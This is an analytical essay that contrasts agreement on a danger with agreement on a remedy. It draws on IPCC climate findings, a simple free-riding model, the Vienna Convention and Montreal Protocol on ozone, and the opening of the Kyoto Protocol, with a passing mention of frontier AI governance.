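# Agreement on the Danger Without Agreement on the Remedy: Climate Treaties Compared with Ozone and AI

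## Agreement on a danger and agreement on a remedy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. In its first assessment, in 1990, the panel's scientists thought it would take "a decade or more" to detect human-caused warming unequivocally in the measurements. In 2021 their successors called human influence on the climate "unequivocal", and the panel's 195 member governments approved the sentence. Over the same 31 years, the world's annual emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) from fossil fuels and cement rose 62 per cent, from 22.7 to 36.9 billion tonnes. By 2024 they had reached 38.6 billion, according to Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026).

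As the evidence on climate change grew stronger, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, but their promises have stayed far below what the findings imply. The latest national pledges, if every country kept them, would lower greenhouse gas emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, while the UN Environment Programme's lowest-warming pathway requires 45 per cent, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). On ozone, governments moved from a general statement of concern to binding cuts within a few years. Governments now also discuss dangers from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the climate and ozone records are obvious precedents. Which precedent fits depends on whether governments lack agreement on the danger or on the remedy.

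### Two kinds of agreement

Hazard consensus means that experts agree a danger exists and is serious, and governments accept their judgment. People can agree that a danger exists without agreeing on its size or timing. In 1995 IPCC delegates agreed that humans influence the climate, but conceded in the same text that scientists' ability to quantify that influence was "currently limited". A government may also accept that the damage will be large but expect most of it to fall on people who are not yet born. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, tallies emissions each year. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) addresses timing by estimating that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

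Remedy consensus is agreement on what would reduce the danger, who must do it and who bears the cost. Experts can largely settle what works. The Global Carbon Project's researchers find that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add. Expertise helps less in deciding who must act. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) reports that China produces 32 per cent of fossil CO2 emissions, the United States 13, India 8 and the European Union 6. India's emissions are on course to rise by 4.4 per cent in 2026, while those of the other three fall. The findings of climate science are compatible with more than one way of sharing the cuts. An equal percentage cut for all would weigh most on India, which is still building its power stations and roads, while a rule based on past emissions would shift the weight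 to Europe and North America.

The country that builds a wind farm need not be the country that pays for it. Negotiators separate who acts from who pays by using side payments, which give a country enough money or technology that joining a treaty leaves it no worse off.

Johan Rockström, who directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, argued in October 2026 that the climate problem no longer comes from a lack of scientific evidence but from a lack of political decisions (reported in Lebanon24, *The World Faces Four Decisive Years*, 2026). In the terms above, he holds that hazard consensus is complete enough and remedy consensus is not. This is fair as a description of agreement that the danger exists, but less obviously right about its size and timing, since governments can accept the same report and still weigh it very differently.

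### How governments come to accept a finding

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its official role is to assess research on the risk of human-caused climate change, the harm it could do, and "options for adaptation and mitigation", meaning ways to adjust to the change or limit it (quoted in Hicks and Ward 2013). Any member country of the UN or the WMO may take part, and the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* reserve all major decisions for the plenary of member governments.

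Scientists write the reports by assessing published research, and do no new experiments for the purpose. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, lead authors write parts of chapters, coordinating lead authors run the chapter teams, and review editors check that the teams have dealt with reviewers' comments. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 234 authors from 66 countries worked on the 2021 report on the physical science. Experts and governments read three drafts and sent more than 70,000 comments, a figure from Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*.

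Governments then treat the long report and its short summary differently. They "accept" the long report, which under the procedures of the IPCC (2018) means that delegates regard it as "comprehensive, objective and balanced" without having debated and agreed each line. Delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, which in 2021 took two weeks of remote meetings. Edwards and Schneider explain the reason for this care in *The 1995 IPCC Report*. The full 1995 assessment ran to well over 2,000 pages of technical prose, so journalists and politicians would in practice rely on the summaries.

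Consensus lets any delegation hold up a sentence, so the final wording tends to reflect what the least willing government would accept. This makes the text cautious, but it also gives it a political weight that a journal paper lacks, because governments cannot easily disown sentences their own delegates approved. Governments also shape the outline, nominate authors and comment on drafts well before the final session, so the summary is not a purely scientific document. The process is not secure either, since governments have yet to agree on a date for the next assessment, which may come too late for the Paris Agreement's 2028 review of progress, as Lebanon24 also reported.

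Under the panel's governing principles, its reports should be neutral on policy, a rule its members usually shorten to "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". An IPCC author may write that a given temperature limit requires emissions to fall by a given amount before a given date, but not that governments ought to adopt the limit or that India should cut less than Germany. One reason is that how much risk to run and how to share the cost of reducing it are questions of value, on which a climatologist has no special authority. Another is that delegates with opposed interests have to approve every line, and they could hardly do so if the text included a recommendation that one of them pay.

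The panel's mandate covers everything involved in agreeing on a danger, but only part of what is involved in agreeing on a remedy. Through the "options", it covers what works, but not who acts or who pays. This probably helps explain why the findings could become so firm, because a government that approves them takes on no duty to act.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's first assessment was less tentative than its forecast about detection might suggest. It listed as certain that a natural greenhouse effect exists and that human emissions were raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases, which would warm the Earth further. Donella Meadows reproduced the list for general readers. Scientists had not yet detected the signal of human-caused warming in the temperature record. The sentence on detection, which Axios' *IPCC's journey from "probable" to "unequivocal" on human-caused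 warming* (2021) quotes, was about those observations, not the mechanism.

At the plenary in Madrid in November 1995, government delegates disputed how the draft summary of the IPCC's second assessment described the human influence on climate. After long discussion, they accepted the adjective "discernible", proposed by Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the panel. The account on doc.surf, an online encyclopaedia copy, adds that the IPCC then required Ben Santer, who had led the chapter behind the finding, to bring its text into line with the new wording. *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* also credits Bolin with a critical part in winning over every delegation. According to the IPCC (2007), the second assessment provided key input to the negotiations that produced the Kyoto Protocol two years later, so delegates who expected costly commitments to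 follow had a reason to contest the wording.

From 2001 the reports defined "likely" as a chance above 66 per cent and "very likely" as above 90 per cent. The table lists each report's key word with the world's fossil CO2 emissions in the same year, taken from Open Climate Data.

| Year | Key word | The claim that the word qualified | Fossil CO2 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | "unequivocal" detection "not likely for a decade or more" | Observations reveal the enhanced greenhouse effect | 22.7 |
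| 1995 | "discernible" | Humans influence the global climate | 23.5 |
| 2001 | "likely" | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming of the last 50 years | 25.7 |
| 2007 | "very likely" | Greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | 31.5 |
| 2013 | "extremely likely" | Human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | 35.3 |
| 2021 | "unequivocal" | Human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | 36.9 |

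The claims in the third column differ in ways that matter a little. "Extremely likely" in 2013 meant a probability of 95 to 100 per cent and applied to a fairly demanding statement about the dominant cause of warming. "Unequivocal" in 2021 applied to the simpler statement that humans have warmed the planet. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the two summaries, quotes one author, Ed Hawkins of the University of Reading, who called the 2021 sentence a statement of fact and pointed out that every government had agreed to it. Even so, the scientists' confidence clearly grew. In 1990 they had expected to wait a decade or more before using the word "unequivocal", and it took three decades.

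The last column needs a qualification because emissions did not climb every year. According to CSIRO, they fell by 3.3 per cent when the Soviet Union broke up, by 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and by 5.7 per cent in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and growth resumed each time. For 2026 the Global Carbon Project expects a fall of 0.4 per cent, with a range of a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise, and its researchers attribute the drop in oil use to the conflict in Iran. None of these falls came from a treaty. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation and other land-use changes, should still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes this year.

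However, total emissions grew by only 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, and 40 economies grew while significantly cutting their fossil emissions. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the IPCC, so the table cannot prove that the IPCC's findings had no effect. It does show that firm findings approved by every government were not enough to bring emissions down.

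### Conventions, protocols and free riding

Governments take on binding duties through treaties, not through findings, and in environmental law they often do so in two stages. A framework convention states a shared goal and leaves binding duties to later agreements, known as protocols. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 committed its members to avoiding dangerous interference with the climate without saying how much any of them had to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol, five years later, set emissions targets for some of them. The two stages correspond fairly closely to agreement on a danger and agreement on a remedy. A government can join the convention once it accepts that the hazard is real, and it faces the question of who does what only when a protocol is negotiated. Defenders of this method say it lets governments start with what everybody accepts and build institutions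 in the meantime. The worry is that governments can stay at the first stage for a long time and count it as progress.

Signing a treaty does not by itself bind a country to it. The country must also ratify it, confirming it through its own constitutional procedure, often a vote in the legislature. Most treaties take effect only after a stated number of countries have ratified them. No higher authority can force a government to ratify, and a government that has ratified can usually withdraw after giving notice.

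This would matter less if each country kept the benefit of its own effort. But CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so Norway benefits as much from a tonne cut in Brazil as from a tonne cut at home. Each country is therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from other countries' cuts while making none. A small example shows how large the temptation is.

### Ten countries

In a simple example, ten equal countries emit the same harmful gas. A cut by any one of them costs that country 4 units and gives all ten 1 unit each in avoided damage. A country that cuts alone ends up 3 units worse off, while the other nine each gain 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 units at a cost of 4, which leaves it 6 units better off.

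So every country prefers ten cuts to none, yet each does better by staying out. If a country expects *n* of the others to cut, it receives *n* + 1 and pays 4 by joining them, or receives *n* and pays nothing by staying out. Staying out is therefore better by 3 units, whatever the value of *n*. If all nine others cut, a free rider gets 9, whereas it would get 6 by joining them. If all ten countries reason this way, none cuts and each gets nothing.

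Ratification rules can change this calculation, up to a point. If a treaty takes effect only when all ten countries ratify it, a country that refuses stands to lose 6 units, which gives it a reason to ratify. But the other nine would still do better to go ahead without the holdout, since each would gain 9 units, pay 4 and keep 5. The holdout can foresee this, refuse, and gain 9 units from their efforts. Other countries can follow the same reasoning until five members are left. If one of those five left, the remaining four would each gain 4 and pay 4, so they would have no reason to continue, and the country that left would get nothing. The threat to abandon the treaty is therefore believable at that size, and the membership holds. The five members gain a net 1 unit each and the five outsiders gain 5 each, a total of 30 units out of a possible 60.

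Now suppose a chemist finds a substitute, a product or process that does the same job without the harm, and the cost of a cut falls from 4 to 0.5. A country that cuts gains 1 from its own cut and pays 0.5, so it is better off by 0.5 whatever the others do. All ten countries therefore cut, each ends up 9.5 units ahead, and the treaty has little left to enforce. Substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, are the best-known real case of such a fall in cost.

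In both versions of the example, the countries agree completely about the hazard, and each believes that every cut is worth 1 unit to it. The drop in cost alone makes the ten reluctant countries willing to cut.

Beliefs about the hazard also matter. If the substitute stays cheap but one country now expects only 0.02 units of benefit from each cut, it expects to gain 0.2 units when all ten countries cut, while its own cut costs 0.5. By its own estimate, it loses by joining even a treaty that everybody obeys. This refusal differs from free riding, because a free rider wants the treaty to exist.

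| Gain a country expects from each cut | Cost of its own cut | Net result if it cuts alone | Net result if all ten cut | Its best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −3 | +6 | Favour a treaty and stay out of it |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +9.5 | Cut, whatever the others do |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | −0.48 | −0.3 | Refuse even a complete treaty |

A government can arrive at 0.02 in several ways. It may think there is only a 2 per cent chance that the danger is real. It may accept the danger but expect a fiftieth of the damage its neighbours fear. Or it may agree with them on both points but care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss of 1 unit in 80 years counts for about 0.02 today. Better attribution of past warming answers doubts about whether the danger is real, but does little to change how much a government cares about the distant future.

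The same arithmetic limits what evidence can do. When a cut costs 0.5, a country that expects a benefit of less than 0.05 from each cut refuses outright, one that expects between 0.05 and 0.5 wants a treaty but is tempted to free-ride, and one that expects more than 0.5 acts alone. When the remedy is this cheap, firmer findings can move a country from refusing to acting alone. When a cut costs 4, a country acts alone only if it expects more than 4 units from each cut. A government that already believes the scientists and expects 1 unit will not reach that threshold by believing them more strongly. If the cost of cutting CO2 has been nearer to 4 than to 0.5 for most countries since 1990, the contrast between the IPCC's wording and the world's emissions is roughly what one should expect.

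The example differs from real negotiations mainly in that ten equal countries with equal beliefs never have to argue about who should act or who should pay. Including the doubting country creates that argument. The other nine will use the cheap substitute whether or not it joins them, so joining would leave it 0.48 units worse off. But each of the nine would gain a full unit from the doubting country's cut, so they could persuade it to join with a side payment of a little more than 0.05 units each, if they could agree on who sends the money.

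## Ozone: the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists working for General Motors developed them around 1930 as refrigerants that would not burn or poison people, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean circuit boards. By 1974 the world's factories made roughly 800,000 tonnes a year of the two most common types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. Fire extinguishers contained halons, related compounds that include bromine.

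Sixteen years later, governments had agreed to stop making nearly all of these gases. As on climate, they adopted a framework convention first, in 1985, and then a protocol, in 1987, but only thirty months separated the two. Scientists still disagreed about the size of the hazard at the time, so firm science does not fully explain why governments acted.

### From the hypothesis to London, 1974–1990

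In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down, and they drift up into the stratosphere over many years. Ultraviolet light there splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). It can repeat this cycle many thousands of times, so a small quantity of CFCs can destroy a great deal of ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops.

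American consumers stopped buying many aerosol sprays before anyone had observed thinning of the ozone layer, and in 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from all but essential aerosols. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. In 1980 the European Community asked its members to cut aerosol use by 30 per cent and to freeze production capacity. The freeze cost producers little because much of their capacity was idle. World use of CFCs fell for some years, then rose again as their use in refrigeration, foam and electronics grew.

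The UN Environment Programme began treaty negotiations in 1982. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on CFC aerosols, while the European Community proposed a cap on production capacity. Each group wanted the other to adopt what it had already done at home, and neither would give way, so in March 1985 delegates adopted the Vienna Convention without any cuts. WMO (2025) credits the convention with recognising ozone depletion as a global problem. The parties promised research and "appropriate measures" but set no quantity or date. Delegates also attached a resolution calling for new talks on a protocol, with 1987 as the target. According to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), concrete obligations came only with that protocol.

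Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third each October. No modeller had predicted such a loss. The discovery of this "ozone hole" put pressure on the protocol talks, which resumed in December 1986. The United States opened with a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted little more than a freeze. They compromised on a 50 per cent cut, although nobody had calculated that halving consumption would protect the ozone layer.

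Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons and took effect in January 1989. In London in June 1990, its members replaced the planned halving of CFCs with a complete phase-out and added two industrial solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen in 1992, they agreed to an earlier phase-out deadline.

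| Meeting | Cuts in CFC consumption for industrialised countries, against 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20 per cent from 1993, 50 per cent from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 20 per cent from 1993, 50 per cent from 1995, 85 per cent from 1997, 100 per cent from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent from 1994, 100 per cent from 1996 |

### What governments knew when they signed

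By September 1987 scientists had established that CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere, that chlorine destroys ozone in the laboratory, and that ozone over Antarctica collapsed every spring. They did not yet know why it collapsed. Some blamed chlorine reacting on the surface of ice clouds. Others thought that changing winds carried ozone-poor air up from below, or that solar activity produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed the ozone. Because delegates did not know which explanation was right, they largely left the ozone hole out of their negotiations.

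The decisive experiment was still under way when countries signed the Protocol. In August and September 1987 NASA flew aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the ozone hole and measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, on the same flights. Ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose sharply. The researchers announced their results about two weeks after the signing. Evidence of thinning over populated regions came in March 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists organised by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by roughly 2 to 3 per cent since 1969.

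Forecasts of the eventual loss had not grown firmer either. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued CFC emissions would reduce ozone by about 7 per cent. Its estimate rose to about 16 per cent in 1979, then fell to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. A government that followed these forecasts had less reason to worry when it signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 than in 1979. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, describes the protocol in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) as a precaution based on theory, taken before anyone had measured damage outside Antarctica.

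There was still some agreement on the hazard. Modellers whom the UN Environment Programme brought together in Würzburg in April 1987 found that their projections broadly matched when they used the same emissions, and that ozone would decline even if countries froze their CFC use. Everyone also accepted that CFCs persist for fifty to a hundred years, so any damage would continue for decades after it became visible. Delegates knew the direction and persistence of the danger but were unsure of its size. The IPCC's delegates were in much the same position on climate in 1995. On ozone, governments agreed at this stage to a binding halving of CFC use, and tightened the limit as the evidence came in.

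One reason may be that the industrialised countries that emitted most of the CFCs were also the likely victims, since they lay at high latitudes near the expanding polar holes. Jesse Reynolds makes this point in *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet. In the terms of the ten-country example, these countries expected a large gain from each cut, including their own. The argument fits the United States and Scandinavia well. It fits Britain and France less well, since they were as exposed as the United States but resisted controls until about 1988, so the location of the damage cannot explain the whole difference.

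### What the manufacturers said

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest was DuPont, an American firm with about a quarter of the world market. Its main European rivals were Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain, Atochem in France, Hoechst in West Germany and Montefluos in Italy. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and its rivals also sold many other products, so a ban threatened a product line but not the survival of any of these companies.

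DuPont disputed the science during the 1970s but made a promise that it later found hard to escape. In 1975 it announced in newspaper advertisements that it would stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harming health by damaging the ozone layer. It also began searching for substitutes and identified several candidates, including the refrigerant now called HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. Around 1980, when the Reagan administration's arrival made further regulation look unlikely, the company all but stopped this research.

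In September 1986, with protocol talks about to resume, an alliance of American CFC producers and users said it would support international limits on growth. DuPont added that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if regulation gave companies a reason to invest. European producers suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a treaty so that it could sell it, and their governments negotiated accordingly. West Germany was the first large member of the European Community to favour deeper cuts.

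DuPont supported a phase-out only after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In early March 1988 three US senators reminded the company of its 1975 promise, and its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel reported later that month, and within ten days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. ICI and other European producers moved towards a phase-out over the following year. In March 1989 the European Community and the United States both backed ending production by 2000. Firmer evidence changed DuPont's position quickly, but the company already had a promise on record, a treaty due to take effect within months and possible substitutes in its laboratories.

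James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont supported regulation partly because it expected to profit from it. Ordinary CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits because the patents had expired long ago. A ban would force customers to switch to new chemicals that only a few firms could make. This explains why a small, technically advanced industry might accept a ban, but it does not show that DuPont's managers were sure of the outcome in 1986. Substitutes still had to pass years of toxicity tests, and ICI was as well placed as DuPont to make them.

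### Whether the substitutes came before the treaty

The usual explanation for Montreal's success, that cheap substitutes made it possible, is true for some uses of CFCs but not others. A 2019 *New York Times* editorial gave the lack of a similar quick technical fix as one reason carbon emissions had proved harder to address. Reynolds agreed, noting that the few firms that made CFCs also had replacements available or in development. If substitutes were the whole explanation, ozone would offer little guidance for problems that lack them.

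| Use of CFCs or halons | What replaced them | Position in September 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Propane and butane, pump sprays | On sale since the 1970s, usually cheaper than CFCs |
| Plastic foam | Hydrocarbons, water, less harmful fluorocarbons | Available for some foams, under development for others |
| Refrigeration and car air conditioning | HFC-134a and less harmful fluorocarbons | Mostly not on sale; industry expected the new chemicals to cost about two to five times as much |
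| Cleaning of circuit boards | Water, plant-based solvents, soldering that needs no cleaning | Most users thought replacement difficult |
| Fire extinguishers (halons) | Recycled halon, carbon dioxide, other agents | No substitute that did the job equally well |

European and Japanese firms still used a great deal of CFCs in aerosols, so they could meet much of the first cuts at little or no cost. Products already in shops made it possible to halve CFC use by 1998, but not to phase out CFCs completely.

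Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that firms developed most of the cheap substitutes because of the treaty. Governments had relied on firms to estimate what was feasible, he finds, but the firms had no reason to find out until the Protocol gave them one in 1987. The Protocol also required members to have experts review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. The technology panel drew its members largely from companies that used CFCs. They included refrigeration and electronics engineers, who knew where cuts were possible and learned about new ones from each other. In 1989 the panel concluded that industrialised countries could eliminate nearly all their use of CFCs by 2000. Delegates added a phase-out to the treaty the following year, firms then invested to meet the new deadline, and the next review found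 that further cuts were feasible.

The electronics industry's experience supports Parson. Manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and military purchasing standards effectively required it. In January 1988, four months after the signing, the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced a solvent based on compounds from citrus peel. Electronics firms then formed an association to share methods, and the US military revised its standards. Northern Telecom, a Canadian manufacturer, eliminated CFC-113 by about 1992 and reported that it had spent roughly $1 million on new equipment and saved about $4 million. Engineers could have found these savings years earlier but had no reason to look for them.

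The timing of research on refrigerants also supports Parson. DuPont cut its search for substitutes when regulation receded around 1980 and expanded it when regulation returned in 1986. Within months of the signing, rival producers pooled their toxicity tests on the main candidates, and both ICI and DuPont were making HFC-134a commercially within about four years. But the outcome also depended on chemistry. DuPont had known about HFC-134a since the 1970s, and a treaty could not have produced a substitute within a decade if no suitable molecule had existed. Halons are a partial test of how much a substitute matters, because industrialised countries ended production in 1994 without an equal one. They recycled existing stocks and reserved them for essential uses. One such use, halon 1301 in civil aviation, persists, and governments were still discussing it this summer, according to the Earth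 Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

The most defensible reading is that cheap replacements in aerosols made the initial 50 per cent cut acceptable, and the treaty then lowered the cost of cutting the rest. In the ten-country example, the cost of a cut is fixed at either 4 units or 0.5. The cost of cutting CFCs depended partly on what governments had agreed, because no firm would build a factory for an expensive refrigerant while its customers could still buy the cheap one. Governments signed before they knew the final cost, which turned out to be lower than industry had said.

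Not everyone accepts that the cost was low. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American advocacy group that opposes most environmental regulation, argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that the costs were substantial and remained so, that the threat was less serious and imminent than scientists had claimed, and that compliance was uneven. It is right that there were costs. Owners of cars and commercial refrigerators had to replace or convert equipment, the price of remaining CFCs rose steeply, and smugglers brought illegal supplies into the United States in the 1990s. It is also right about compliance. Russia and several of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline, and atmospheric measurements published in 2018 revealed new emissions of CFC-11, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China and which later fell.

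The claim about the threat is weaker, since ozone loss over Antarctica far exceeded anything modellers had forecast before 1985. US government estimates, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later used to compare Montreal with Kyoto, put the benefits far above the costs. The estimates depend heavily on projected skin cancers and the value analysts place on a life, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But to reverse the conclusion, the institute would need to show costs many times larger than those on record.

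### How the treaty settled who acts and who pays

Governments first had to define what each would cut. The European producers exported about a third of their output and wanted limits on production alone, which would have left importing countries dependent on them. Delegates chose to limit both production and consumption, and defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports. They also weighted each gas by its power to destroy ozone, so each industrialised country had a combined limit for its CFCs and could meet it with the cheapest mix of cuts.

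Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year, against roughly a kilogram in rich countries, could delay every cut by ten years and increase their use in the meantime to meet basic domestic needs. They were given more time because they had caused little of the damage, a principle that climate negotiators later called common but differentiated responsibilities. The exemption also left room for a large increase in use. China and India, neither of which signed in 1987, together had about 1.9 billion people. If both had raised their use to the 0.3 kilogram limit, they would have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, about half of the world's consumption in 1986.

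The Protocol also gave countries an economic reason to join, since those that stayed out risked losing both their suppliers and some of their customers. Within a year of the treaty's entry into force, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption, so selling to outsiders used up its own allowance.

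In the expensive version of the ten-country example, staying out is better by 3 units whatever the others do. Suppose that an outsider also loses 0.5 units for each member that refuses to trade with it, while members lose nothing because they can buy from one another. With five members, an outsider loses 2.5 units, which is less than 3, so it stays out. With six it loses 3 and is indifferent. With seven it loses 3.5 and does better to join, and each new member raises the loss for those still outside. Trade limits are therefore weak until a treaty has enough members. This helps to explain why the Protocol could take effect only after eleven countries with at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption had ratified it. Once the United States, Japan and the European Community were all members, South Korea, which exported electronics and cars, had good reason to join, and it did so in 1992.

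Trade limits were not enough to bring in China and India, which had large home markets and growing CFC industries. Both argued that rich countries had created the problem and should pay for the solution. In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries contribute according to the scale that sets their UN dues, and the fund covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra amount a factory must spend to operate without CFCs. This fits the definition of a side payment almost exactly. Seven industrialised and seven developing countries sit on the fund's executive committee, so neither group controls the money alone. The first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

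The United States had opposed the fund until a few weeks before the London meeting, partly because officials feared that it would become a precedent for climate. They accepted it only after delegates added a clause saying that the arrangement did not prejudge how governments would handle other environmental problems. The sums were modest because few firms made or used the gases. Reynolds argues that the benefits of ending CFCs exceeded the costs by so much that rich countries could afford to pay others not to start production. This plausibly explains why they agreed to pay, though they did so three years after the Protocol.

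The last element is the adjustment procedure. In most treaties a tighter limit binds only the governments that ratify it, so each government decides again whether to join. The Protocol lets members tighten the schedule for gases already on its list by consensus or, as a last resort, by a two-thirds vote. The new schedule binds every member after six months without separate ratification. Members have never needed the vote. New gases and new institutions, including the fund, still require an amendment that each country must ratify. The CFC phase-out of 1990 was an adjustment, so a government that had joined in 1988 to halve its use became bound to end it, under a procedure it had accepted when it joined.

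Funding remains an issue. The fund now pays mainly for phasing out hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of CFC replacements, and for cutting the HFCs that the Kigali Amendment of 2016 added to the treaty. The treaty's technology and economic panel estimated that developing countries would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, announced that governments had agreed in November 2026 on 695 million, including 335 million unspent from earlier years. The total for 2024 to 2026 had been a record 965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The secretariat calls the new package adequate, but it is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate. The shortfall will be borne by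 countries that accepted their duties on the understanding that others would pay the extra cost.

### The measured result

Every country has ratified the Protocol, and its members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The atmosphere responds slowly because the gases already released last so long. Their level in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

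The size of the hole in any one year is a poorer guide, because it depends heavily on the weather over Antarctica. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tonnes on 29 September 2025, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole, and reports an average extent of about 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as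 in 2000. Such estimates come from models, but they compare the same weather with different amounts of chlorine and bromine, which a comparison of years cannot do.

The latest full scientific assessment, published by the WMO and the UN Environment Programme in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if governments kept their policies. The next is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Those dates may slip. The Protocol does not limit CFCs and similar gases used as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that almost none would escape. The 2022 assessment found larger leaks than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Newer research, reported in Down To Earth's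 *Repair delayed* (2026), suggests that these leaks and debris from spacecraft could delay recovery by up to a decade. That would push Antarctic recovery into the 2070s, about a century after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis.

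## Kyoto: binding targets for some countries

Governments reused much of the ozone method for climate. In the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, they cited the Montreal Protocol in the preamble and promised that rich countries would pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of some measures in poor ones, nearly the same phrase negotiators had used for the ozone fund two years earlier. They then took five and a half years to agree on a protocol with binding cuts, compared with two and a half years for ozone. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 set emissions targets for 38 countries and the European Community, but none for the other countries that joined.

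### What the 1992 convention settled

Article 2 of the convention (United Nations, 1992) commits members to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would "prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by humans). Governments wrote this danger into law before scientists had detected human-caused warming. Article 3 adds that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. But the delegates named no concentration, temperature or date, and in the preamble they noted "many uncertainties" about the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change.

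In the 1992 climate convention, countries agreed to protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. Under this principle every country has a duty, but a rich country that has emitted a great deal for a century has a greater one than a poor country that has not. The principle does not determine how much greater, for how long, or at what level of income a country moves from one group to the other. One sentence in the preamble gives two facts in its support: rich countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions, and the share of developing countries would grow as they developed. Indian negotiators could base their case on the first fact and American senators on the second.

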